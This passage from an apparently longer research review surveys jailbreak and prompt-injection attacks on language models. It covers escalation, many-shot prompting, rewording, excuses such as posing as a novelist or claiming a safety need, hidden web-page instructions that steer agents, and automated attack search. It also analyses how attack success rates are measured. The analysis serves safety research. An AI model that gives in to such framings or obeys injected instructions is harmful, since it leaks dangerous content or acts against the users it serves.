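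Both weaknesses may play a part. Each reply makes the next step a more natural continuation, so staying consistent with the conversation conflicts with refusing. A safeguard that mainly examines the user's latest message can also miss the harm, because most of it is in the text the model has already written.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested *Crescendo* on a model with circuit breakers, a kind of extra training meant to interrupt harmful answers. A scoring model rated 54.2% of the automated attacks as successful. The researchers found that its judgments didn't always match their definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand for their main analysis.

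There is less evidence that escalation works on the newest models. *ADVERSA* used an attacker model to hold 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, but three of those succeeded on the first message, without escalation. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first and complied when the attacker reframed the request. The Wharton experiments provide stronger evidence, though on smaller models. They tested commitment as a two-step escalation, in which the researchers asked about a milder substance, got an answer, and then asked about the one they wanted. Commitment produced the largest rise in compliance of the seven principles, from 47% to 83%.

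### Many examples in one prompt

An attacker can also fill a prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then add the real question at the end. Language models readily continue patterns in their prompts, which is how a few worked examples can teach them a new task. In this attack, the same tendency works against the model's training to refuse. A handful of examples may not be enough to outweigh that training, but a long context window has room for hundreds. Mustafa and colleagues trace this method, called many-shot prompting, to a 2024 study by Anil and colleagues.

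Wei and colleagues had already tried a short version, which gave the model a few examples in a structured data format. It worked on 53% of their requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. One of Franco's six fixed tricks also used a few invented examples, so the short version now seems to do little against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. That doesn't show whether hundreds of examples would also do little.

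### Rewording

The smallest change an attacker can make is to reword the request. This works when a model has learned to refuse certain wording rather than the harm itself, which is the simplest form of mismatched generalisation.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected worked less than 10% of the time. But the update seems to have blocked particular prompts more than the idea behind them, since the researchers could make the most effective prompts work more often by changing some of the words. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%.

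Euphemisms still help attacks a little on newer models. Replacing blunt terms with indirect ones raised Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's weighted score from 7% to 16% on GPT-5, from 7% to 15% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 21% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Asking how an investigator would detect a crime, rather than how to commit it, was far more effective, with weighted scores between 82% and 87% on all three models. An answer about detection can describe the crime in detail, but many people have good reasons to ask how to spot a phishing email, and a judge may count an ordinary, useful answer as a leak.

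### Instructions in web pages and documents

In all these attacks, the attacker talks to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model will read later, while it is doing a task for somebody else.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to compare hotels and book one, and the agent opens several web pages. The owner of one page may have included a sentence telling AI agents to choose that hotel or to send the user's details to some address. The agent may obey it, like the assistant that forwards private email. The user may never see the page, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the company that runs the agent. The same can happen with a shared document or a product review.

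The two weaknesses described by Wei and colleagues don't explain this very well. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but booking a hotel or sending an email is not harmful in itself. It is wrong here because of who asked for it, and a prompt has no reliable mark of who wrote which part. The attacker can also use techniques from the other families, such as claiming that the text comes from the agent's developer.

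In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, plainly worded injections succeeded about 45% of the time against agents running Qwen3-4B. That is a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

### Attacks written by another model

An attacker can have a language model write the prompt for any of these techniques by giving it a goal and perhaps a description of the technique. In 2023 Wei and colleagues were already using GPT-4 to find the sensitive phrases in a request so that they could disguise them. Shah and colleagues used it to invent their characters and write the prompts that introduced them. Producing 45 answers on one harmful topic cost less than $3 and took less than ten minutes. Shah and colleagues estimated that a person would need one to four hours to produce one successful attack by hand, or 10 to 30 minutes with the model's help.

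More elaborate versions use feedback. The attacker model sends a prompt to the target, reads the refusal and tries again, while a scoring model estimates how close each answer came to what the attacker wants. A method called PAIR repeatedly revises one prompt. Another, TAP, grows a tree of different prompts and keeps only the promising branches. Both need only the target's replies.

The attacker model has to cooperate. In *ADVERSA*, the attacker refused three times when its target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look a little safer than it was. Franco avoided this by using "abliterated" versions of the open-weight Qwen models, meaning versions with the refusal direction removed, as Arditi and colleagues had done. So white-box access to one model can help an attacker who has only black-box access to another.

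Franco's success rates show how much feedback adds:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of prompts (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One prompt, revised repeatedly (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed tricks | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The figures for PAIR and TAP are many times higher than those for the fixed tricks, though the PAIR figures cover only some of the requests. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, so writing a prompt for the particular request seems to matter more than revising it many times.

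Fable 5's low attack success rates are partly due to how often it gave no answer. It answered 56% of the tree-search and persuasion prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates still differed widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% in the same order.

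## Why does prompting take less skill?

People learn to tell stories, make excuses and rephrase requests long before they use a chatbot, and a written jailbreak often needs little else. A computed attack needs things that few people have, such as a model's gradients and a program that can use them. This is what an attacker needs to make each kind of attack from scratch:

| | Computed pixels | Computed suffix | Written prompt |
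|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Its gradients, a substitute model or many queries | Usually the gradients of an open-weight model | A chat window |
| Mathematics | Enough calculus to decide what to optimise | The same | None |
| Code | A program that runs the model and the attack | The same | None |
| Computing power | Up to a few minutes per image | Often an hour or more on a data-centre chip | Only what the chatbot's owner supplies |
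| Feedback during the attack | A label or some numbers | A number for the loss | A reply in words |
| Checking the result | Compare the label with the picture | Read the answer and know whether it is right | The same |

The times in the table come from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on photographs and Hofer and colleagues' runs of GCG. Written prompts are easier in every row except the last, which is about checking whether the attack worked. An attacker can see at once whether a classifier has called a panda a bus, but may have no idea whether a page of fluent chemistry from a chatbot is correct.

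### Ordinary language as a way in

In *Hacc-Man*, Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) describe an arcade machine they built where players try to jailbreak chatbots. Players choose from six opponents, including a children's storyteller they have to get to swear and a car dealer's chatbot they have to talk into giving them a car. They type their attacks on a keyboard and don't need to program anything, because the chatbots accept everyday language.

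A person can write an adversarial prompt by hand, but needs software to add a computed perturbation to an image. Although anyone can take a photograph and give it to a classifier, the perturbation shifts many thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, in a pattern that means nothing to a person.

People writing prompts can also learn more from failed attempts than people altering pixels can. When an attack on an image classifier fails, the classifier returns the correct label and perhaps a confidence score, and the attacker needs more queries to work out which pixels to change. A chatbot usually refuses in a sentence or two, which may mention what was wrong with the request. The attacker can change that part and try again. Like a gradient, the refusal suggests how to change the input, though less precisely, and anyone who can read can use it.

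Refusals aren't always this helpful. Some are a single stock sentence, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. But a person can still tell a flat refusal from a partial answer, and that difference often shows whether the last change to the prompt helped.

Once a prompt works, anyone can paste it without having heard of competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, and the person who wrote it may not know why it works either. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*). The interviewees included software engineers, artists and someone who had worked on a cannabis farm. They worked by trial and error, swapped prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and often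 didn't fully understand why a prompt had worked. Some called the activity "alchemy" or "magic", and Inie noticed that the more senior people were more likely to talk this way.

Inie told Dolan that "anyone with a computer and a decent command of written language" can hack a language model. The interviews can't establish that, because the researchers sought out people who were already doing it, many of whom worked in machine learning or cybersecurity. Valentim and colleagues, who include Inie, write that the study mainly reflects people with high technical fluency. Inie's remark that traditional cybersecurity experts had very little advantage is more informative. If so, the interviewees had a skill that the security profession didn't already teach.

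### What happened when beginners tried

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, compared novices with experts by asking 92 participants to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The novices had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 5 out of 10, and the experts had rated theirs from 6 to 10. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23.

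The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Human annotators then scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

The experts were more likely than the novices to get an answer that scored 2 or 3, and more likely to succeed several times. Some novices got only refusals, but others succeeded, and their attempts fit the idea that people learn from refusals. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of these direct requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

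Novices also invented their own disguises and role-plays, while 41 of the experts imitated well-known prompts. The novices' versions were more varied, perhaps because novices had seen fewer famous examples. Some participants claimed to need the story to keep people safe, an excuse the researchers had not found in existing prompts. Everyone who used this excuse got at least one detailed answer.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116). Yu and colleagues conclude from this that a successful attack doesn't depend on AI assistance. That is probably right for this task, since people without help also did well, but with only 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

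The study tested one task on one model, which is now very old. Anybody can judge a fake news story, so the participants could easily tell whether they had succeeded. All of them, including the novices at jailbreaking, had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25.

A Penn State press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, makes the stronger claim that everyday users' strategies were "just as effective" as expert technical ones at producing biased answers. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024) describe the research behind it in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* In autumn 2023 they ran a 20-day competition, with a top prize of $1,000, for prompts that made AI tools show bias. Fifty-two people from the university submitted 75 prompts. The researchers adapted 66 of these for testing on nine models, and counted 53 (80%) as reproducible.

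The standard for that count was generous. A prompt that asked a model to choose between two options passed if any one of the nine models chose the same option more than 70% of the time. A free-text prompt passed if any model gave even one biased response. More importantly, the paper's main text has no experiment comparing these prompts with technical attacks, so it can't support the words "just as effective".

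Some participants also had no refusal to get past. One asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and found that gay characters were underrepresented, which is a sensible test for bias but not really a jailbreak. Another participant described getting a model to produce problematic material by claiming to be a scholar studying the topic, which is closer to a jailbreak. Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that people without special training can find biases in AI models, but much weaker evidence that they can get past safeguards.

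Mustafa and colleagues argue that anyone can now jailbreak a chatbot. They tested attacks that need no code or special access on seven chatbots, using 15 harmful tasks. Their simplest attack surrounds a harmful request with harmless ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and on all of them with Mistral, Gemini and Grok 3. A prompt in which the user posed as a novelist never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 but always worked on Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. With only 15 tasks, each success adds nearly seven percentage points to a score.

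However, no lay people took part in the case studies by Mustafa and colleagues. The team were academic researchers who had reviewed the literature on jailbreaks, and they tried several versions of the simplest attack to find the one that worked best. The case studies show that some effective attacks are easy to carry out, but not how many people would think of them unaided. People can often look them up, though.

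### Prompts that other people wrote

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts, and 632 of those accounts (79%) had shared only one prompt. They conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing, which seems likely, though one person can have several accounts. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active of these shared 36 prompts across three Discord servers.

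New kinds of prompt usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. People on Discord sometimes asked one another not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts. Some users of these websites packaged a prompt with a model, so visitors didn't have to copy it.

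Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families by how similar their wording was. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small families over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger families. The researchers suggest that people pass on and adapt the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. A newcomer can therefore benefit from other people's trial and error. One website, JailbreakChat, let visitors vote on how well each prompt worked.

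Copied prompts are still unreliable. Yu and colleagues collected 448 from similar sources and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Even the most successful category of prompts avoided an outright refusal only 29% of the time. Just four prompts met the researchers' standard for working across all three models, which included avoiding refusal more than half the time. Shen and colleagues got better results on GPT-3.5, with the average prompt succeeding 68.5% of the time. But they took their test prompts from the 11 largest families, and the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak.

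People who edit a prompt without understanding it can also make it less effective. When Yu and colleagues altered their most effective prompt, renaming the fictional AI made little difference, but removing either its lawless personality or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. A prompt can even make a model less helpful to the attacker. In one test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 readily wrote political campaign emails when asked directly. When a jailbreak prompt gave it a sexual role, it declined because emails were not part of the role.

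A novice with hundreds of prompts to choose from still has to pick a good one. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, automated that choice. They treated it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one without losing too much on the others. Here each machine is one of 70 known jailbreaks, and the reward is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise.

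One of their algorithms, Thompson sampling, records how often each jailbreak has worked. Before each request, it draws a plausible success rate for every jailbreak based on that record and uses the one with the highest draw. A jailbreak that has worked 8 times in 10 will usually beat one that has worked once in 10. One with only a couple of attempts could plausibly be very good or very bad, so the algorithm still tries it occasionally. Testing all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries, but this method needs only one query per request.

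The researchers then attacked 15 open-weight models with 1,239 other requests:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | about 44% |
| Best single jailbreaks | up to 73% |
| Automatic choice, five tries per request | up to 97% |

The last figure counts a request as a success if any of the five tries worked. A single try may have been much less likely to work, since five independent tries that each worked half the time would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Choosing jailbreaks automatically helped most on models where the usual favourites often failed. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one of the best jailbreaks for other models worked only 6% of the time, while a single try with Thompson sampling worked 49% of the time.

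Shukla and colleagues also compared simple requests with complex ones, which used technical jargon that could hide their purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to 50% of the complex requests and 39% of the simple ones. With jailbreaks, the difference averaged about 9 percentage points and reached 26 for some jailbreaks. A novice couldn't write most of the complex requests, but a language model can, and the researchers used one to produce many of them. However, not all the complex requests were reworded versions of the simple ones, so some of the difference may come from their content rather than their wording.

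The researchers conclude that the concern about non-experts is justified, but nobody in the study took the role of one. Running the algorithm takes code, a judge model and thousands of queries, which brings back some of the demands that written prompts avoid. Once somebody has run it, others can reuse the results, much as they can copy a prompt. What the algorithm learned from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model worked 87% of the time on the 27-billion version, two percentage points less than when it learned from the larger model directly.

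A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested mostly open-weight models. Someone who can run one of these can often use a version with its refusals removed, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Ordinary users are more likely to use a commercial chatbot, and the researchers ran only a small test on one, Grok. Using what the algorithm had learned from a small Llama model, they succeeded 21% of the time.

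### Is the comparison fair?

It would be unfair to compare inventing a pixel attack with copying a prompt, because attacks on images can also take little skill. Libraries such as CleverHans let later attackers run pixel attacks without working out the mathematics, and putting tape on a road sign or tilting a photograph never required any. Adversarial suffixes are even easier to reuse, because people can paste them into a chatbot like a written prompt.

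The difference in skill is greater when a copied attack stops working. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) compared jailbreak methods and found that GCG suffixes succeeded 35% to 40% of the time on three Llama models, but 6% on GPT-4 Turbo and 3% on GPT-4. PAIR, which produces readable prompts, succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 36% on GPT-4. An attacker can reword a prompt that fails, which is how Shen and colleagues revived prompts that OpenAI's November 2023 update had weakened. Reading a failed suffix doesn't show how to improve it, so the attacker has to find another or run the gradient search again.

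Writing a good prompt also takes skill. Yu and colleagues say that it often takes "substantial creativity and manual efforts", and the experts in their study outperformed the novices. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent hours on it. Valentim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without AI expertise tended to try prompts opportunistically rather than systematically, though those people were not attempting attacks.

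But much of this skill is ordinary social skill. The Wharton experiments used principles of persuasion from a popular psychology book to raise compliance, and making up a good excuse or telling a convincing story takes the same abilities. Far more people can start from these abilities than from calculus, even if some are much better at them than others.

An attacker can also automate part of the work. Yu and colleagues had a language model revise 766 prompts that had failed in their user study, while another model scored the answers. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts got GPT-3.5 to write the fake story. The system still depended on the researchers' expertise, because they gave it three revision strategies they had learned from studying successful prompts, but someone using a finished version would not need that expertise.

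All this evidence concerns what it takes to get past fairly weak safeguards, and a well-defended model may demand much more skill.

### Using the answer

An answer is only useful to an attacker who can do something with it. For an insult or a fake news story, the text is all the attacker needs, and most people can tell whether it is any good. But to use a laboratory procedure, the attacker has to notice mistakes, fill in missing steps and then carry it out.

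Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied how well novices could answer difficult biology questions with AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The questions had possible relevance to weapons, and the 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

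That is a large improvement. On three of the four question sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But the novices judged their own answers poorly. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Although 83% of them tried to check the models' answers, on many of the tests the models did better alone than with a novice's help. Some novices probably rejected correct answers or chose worse ones.

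The study also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaking is easy, because the models may have answered many of the questions without refusing, in which case participants had no difficulty to report and no need for a jailbreak.

All the tasks were on a computer, too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a randomised laboratory trial, points out that biology benchmarks don't capture hands-on skill or the tacit knowledge people gain by doing the work. A jailbreak can give someone instructions for the work but not practice in doing it.

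Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a malicious novice more than a refusal would. The novice can recognise a refusal and look for a way round it, but may spend a long time trying to make a wrong answer work because nothing signals that it is wrong.

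## How often do prompt attacks succeed, and can the figures be trusted?

Published success rates for attacks on chatbots range from less than 1% to 100%. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse on safety under attack than in ordinary testing. It is harder to say how much worse, because the number of tries and the choice of judge for deciding whether an attack succeeded can change the success rate as much as the attack itself.

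### What goes into a success rate

To measure an attack, researchers choose a set of harmful requests and apply the attack to each one. They send each resulting prompt to the model one or more times, and a judge decides which answers count as successes.

Suppose they send 50 requests four times each. The judge accepts 10 of the 200 answers, and those 10 answers belong to 8 different requests. The attack has then succeeded on 5% of tries but 16% of requests. Either figure could appear in a paper as the attack success rate. A common version counts requests:

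success rate = requests with at least one accepted answer ÷ all requests

The choice of requests can distort the measured success rate even without an attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the ten requests about politics a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. In the earlier study, a small Llama 2 model had answered 31% of the 160 requests without any attack, probably more because of the requests chosen than because of the model.

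### The usual benchmarks

Benchmarks supply ready-made requests and a recommended judge, so that different teams can compare their results.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful tasks, 110 of which include an image. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer is a clear attempt at the task, even a poor one, so a script for secretly recording someone's keystrokes counts even if the code doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate whether a model complies with a harmful request from how well it can carry it out. For most tasks, the judge is a version of Llama 2 that they trained for the purpose. They also found that answer length could change success rates by up to 30% under older judging methods, so they fixed the maximum length at 512 tokens.

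In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) paired each of 100 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. To choose a judge of whether attacks succeeded, they compared six candidates with the majority view of three experts on 300 answers. A keyword rule, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, agreed with the experts only 56% of the time. It wrongly counted 64% of the answers the experts considered harmless as successes. Llama-3-70B, a language model given written instructions for judging, agreed 91% of the time.

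Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or collected 313 requests and tried to measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal, which makes the score zero, and 0 otherwise. For other answers, the score is the average of two ratings, one for being specific and one for being convincing, each rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing therefore scores (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625.

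Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and their own judge scored them 0.01 too high. The HarmBench judge was equally close, despite its looser definition of success. Two years later, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that most judges still overstated success. Many answers that got past a model's refusals were unhelpful because the attack had filled them with irrelevant material.

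### The same attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They used three judges: a keyword rule, a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and the language model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. Qwen3-30B had to give an answer more than 0.5 for it to count. These are some of the success rates, averaged over the three models:

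| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| One prompt, revised repeatedly (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Computed suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Layered science fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

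The rare-language attack translated requests and answers as Yong and colleagues had. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 only repeated the request in English. The model had apparently treated the request as text to translate. Such answers contain no refusal, so the keyword rule counts them as successes.

These small models are poor evidence about larger ones, which can read more languages. But Souly and colleagues had already found a similar problem with GPT-4. They tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic and got mostly vague or incoherent answers.

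No judge was always the strictest. The classifier rejected every answer from DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B accepted more than a third of them. Persuasion ranked seventh of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and first under Qwen3-30B. However, Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts, and the researchers did not systematically check its judgments against independent labels, so the success rate it gave persuasion may be too high.

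Changing the number of tries also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five searches and could collect up to 25 answers. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The limit on answers may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five searches to one.

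Even an accurate judge can make equally vulnerable models look different. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = (share of successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − *a*)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models and still give different success rates for an attack that works equally well on both. Suppose the attack succeeds half the time on each model. If the judge catches 90% of successes on the first model and counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

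### One try or a hundred

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The same attack can have a success rate of 2% or 87%, depending on how many tries the researchers allow. Shukla and colleagues reported a rate of up to 97% when they allowed five tries per request.

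Real tries are not independent in this way, mainly because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance, or that one request in fifty always works and the rest never do. Here is what happens in these cases and two between them:

| Chances behind the 2% average | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
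| Half the requests have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One request in fifty always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single-try average is not enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), going from one try to the maximum number allowed raised one attack's success rate from 12% to 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 4.5% to 9% on GPT-4o.

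Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect within one model. They varied the temperature of Llama 2, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, and collected 49 answers to each request at each temperature. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 answers.

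An attacker may also learn from each refusal and improve later tries, though this doesn't always help much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that, in tests on Gemini, adapting an attack over several steps worked no better than repeating the first step.

Some published comparisons don't account for the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study which concluded that varying a model's sampling settings was a much better attack than GCG, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The study used the best of 392 answers per request for the new method but only one answer for GCG. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

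Repeating a request can work without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, at a commonly used temperature. With one try per request, none worked according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% under the keyword rule and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One researcher's informal reading gave a rate of about 42%.

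Part of the gap between those figures comes from the judges' mistakes, which also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counted 2% of refusals, at random, as successful attacks, a model that refused every time would still appear to fail on 87% of requests after 100 tries. A best-of-100 figure also assumes that the attacker can tell which of the 100 answers is good, which may be hard for a novice.

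### Results from 2025 and 2026 models

The table below includes only results for which the judge and the number of tries are clear. Figures are comparable within a row but not across studies, because the requests and judges differ.

| Test | Attack | Tries per request | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco, 2026 | Tree of prompts | Search up to three steps deep | At least four of five models agree | Opus 4.8: 8.5%; Fable 5: 5.0%; Fable 5.1: 8.8% |
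| Franco, 2026 | Persuasive rewrite | 1 | Same | Opus 4.8: 3.0%; Fable 5: 0.4%; Fable 5.1: 7.6% |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026 | Fiction and similar framings | 1 | One model, counting full answers only | GPT-5: 7%; Claude Sonnet 4: 3%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 33% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | Layered science fiction | 1 | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | Qwen3-8B: 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | Persuasion | 5 | Same | Qwen3-8B: 36% |

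Franco's results depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that the two attacks in its table together succeeded on 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. If one judge's vote were enough, these figures would be 10.4%, 4.5% and 9.9%, and Opus 4.8 would look the most vulnerable instead of Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, they would be 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. The most reliable result is that attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5, because this holds under every rule.

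The panel only reviewed answers that a single scoring model had already flagged. Requiring several judges to agree can remove false successes from that set, but it can't recover any the scoring model missed, so the true rates could be higher. Franco also read a sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened by refusing or objecting, then gave the harmful content anyway. A keyword rule could easily miss such answers.

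*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers, working with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks and tested leading models in June and July 2026.

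Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is consistent with Franco, whose attacks succeeded on 9.2% of attempts at cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, because attacks with that success rate are far from universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Franco's tree search.

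They checked their automatic judge against human labels for 600 answers. It counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than they reported.

### People against programs

Programs are much better than people at attacking image classifiers, but skilled people often do better against language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with people in an online competition. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%.

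The comparison favours the people because the 100% is the collective result of more than 500 participants. An individual would probably have done much worse. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports a separate challenge in which success rates for the main families of jailbreak ranged from 9.4% of conversations, for encodings and other disguises, to 17.2%. Participants could also use automated attacks, which had the highest success rate. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a crowd can find an attack that works even when most attempts fail.

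The FAR.AI test gives a clearer measure of what experience adds. One experienced attacker chose 500 combinations from the same 67 techniques that the random search had used. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |
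| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

The expert mostly did well in the same areas as the random search, so experience seems to have helped more in exploiting weaknesses than in finding new ones. The expert did not produce any universal jailbreaks for the two strongest models. But this was only one expert using fixed prompts, and a person who could revise each prompt after reading the reply might have done better.

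Automatic judges can also distort contests between attackers. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which an automatic tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks. Human judges awarded no points for attacks on one of the models. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack program built to maximise a judge's score can learn to fool the judge instead of the target, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

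### What the rates leave out

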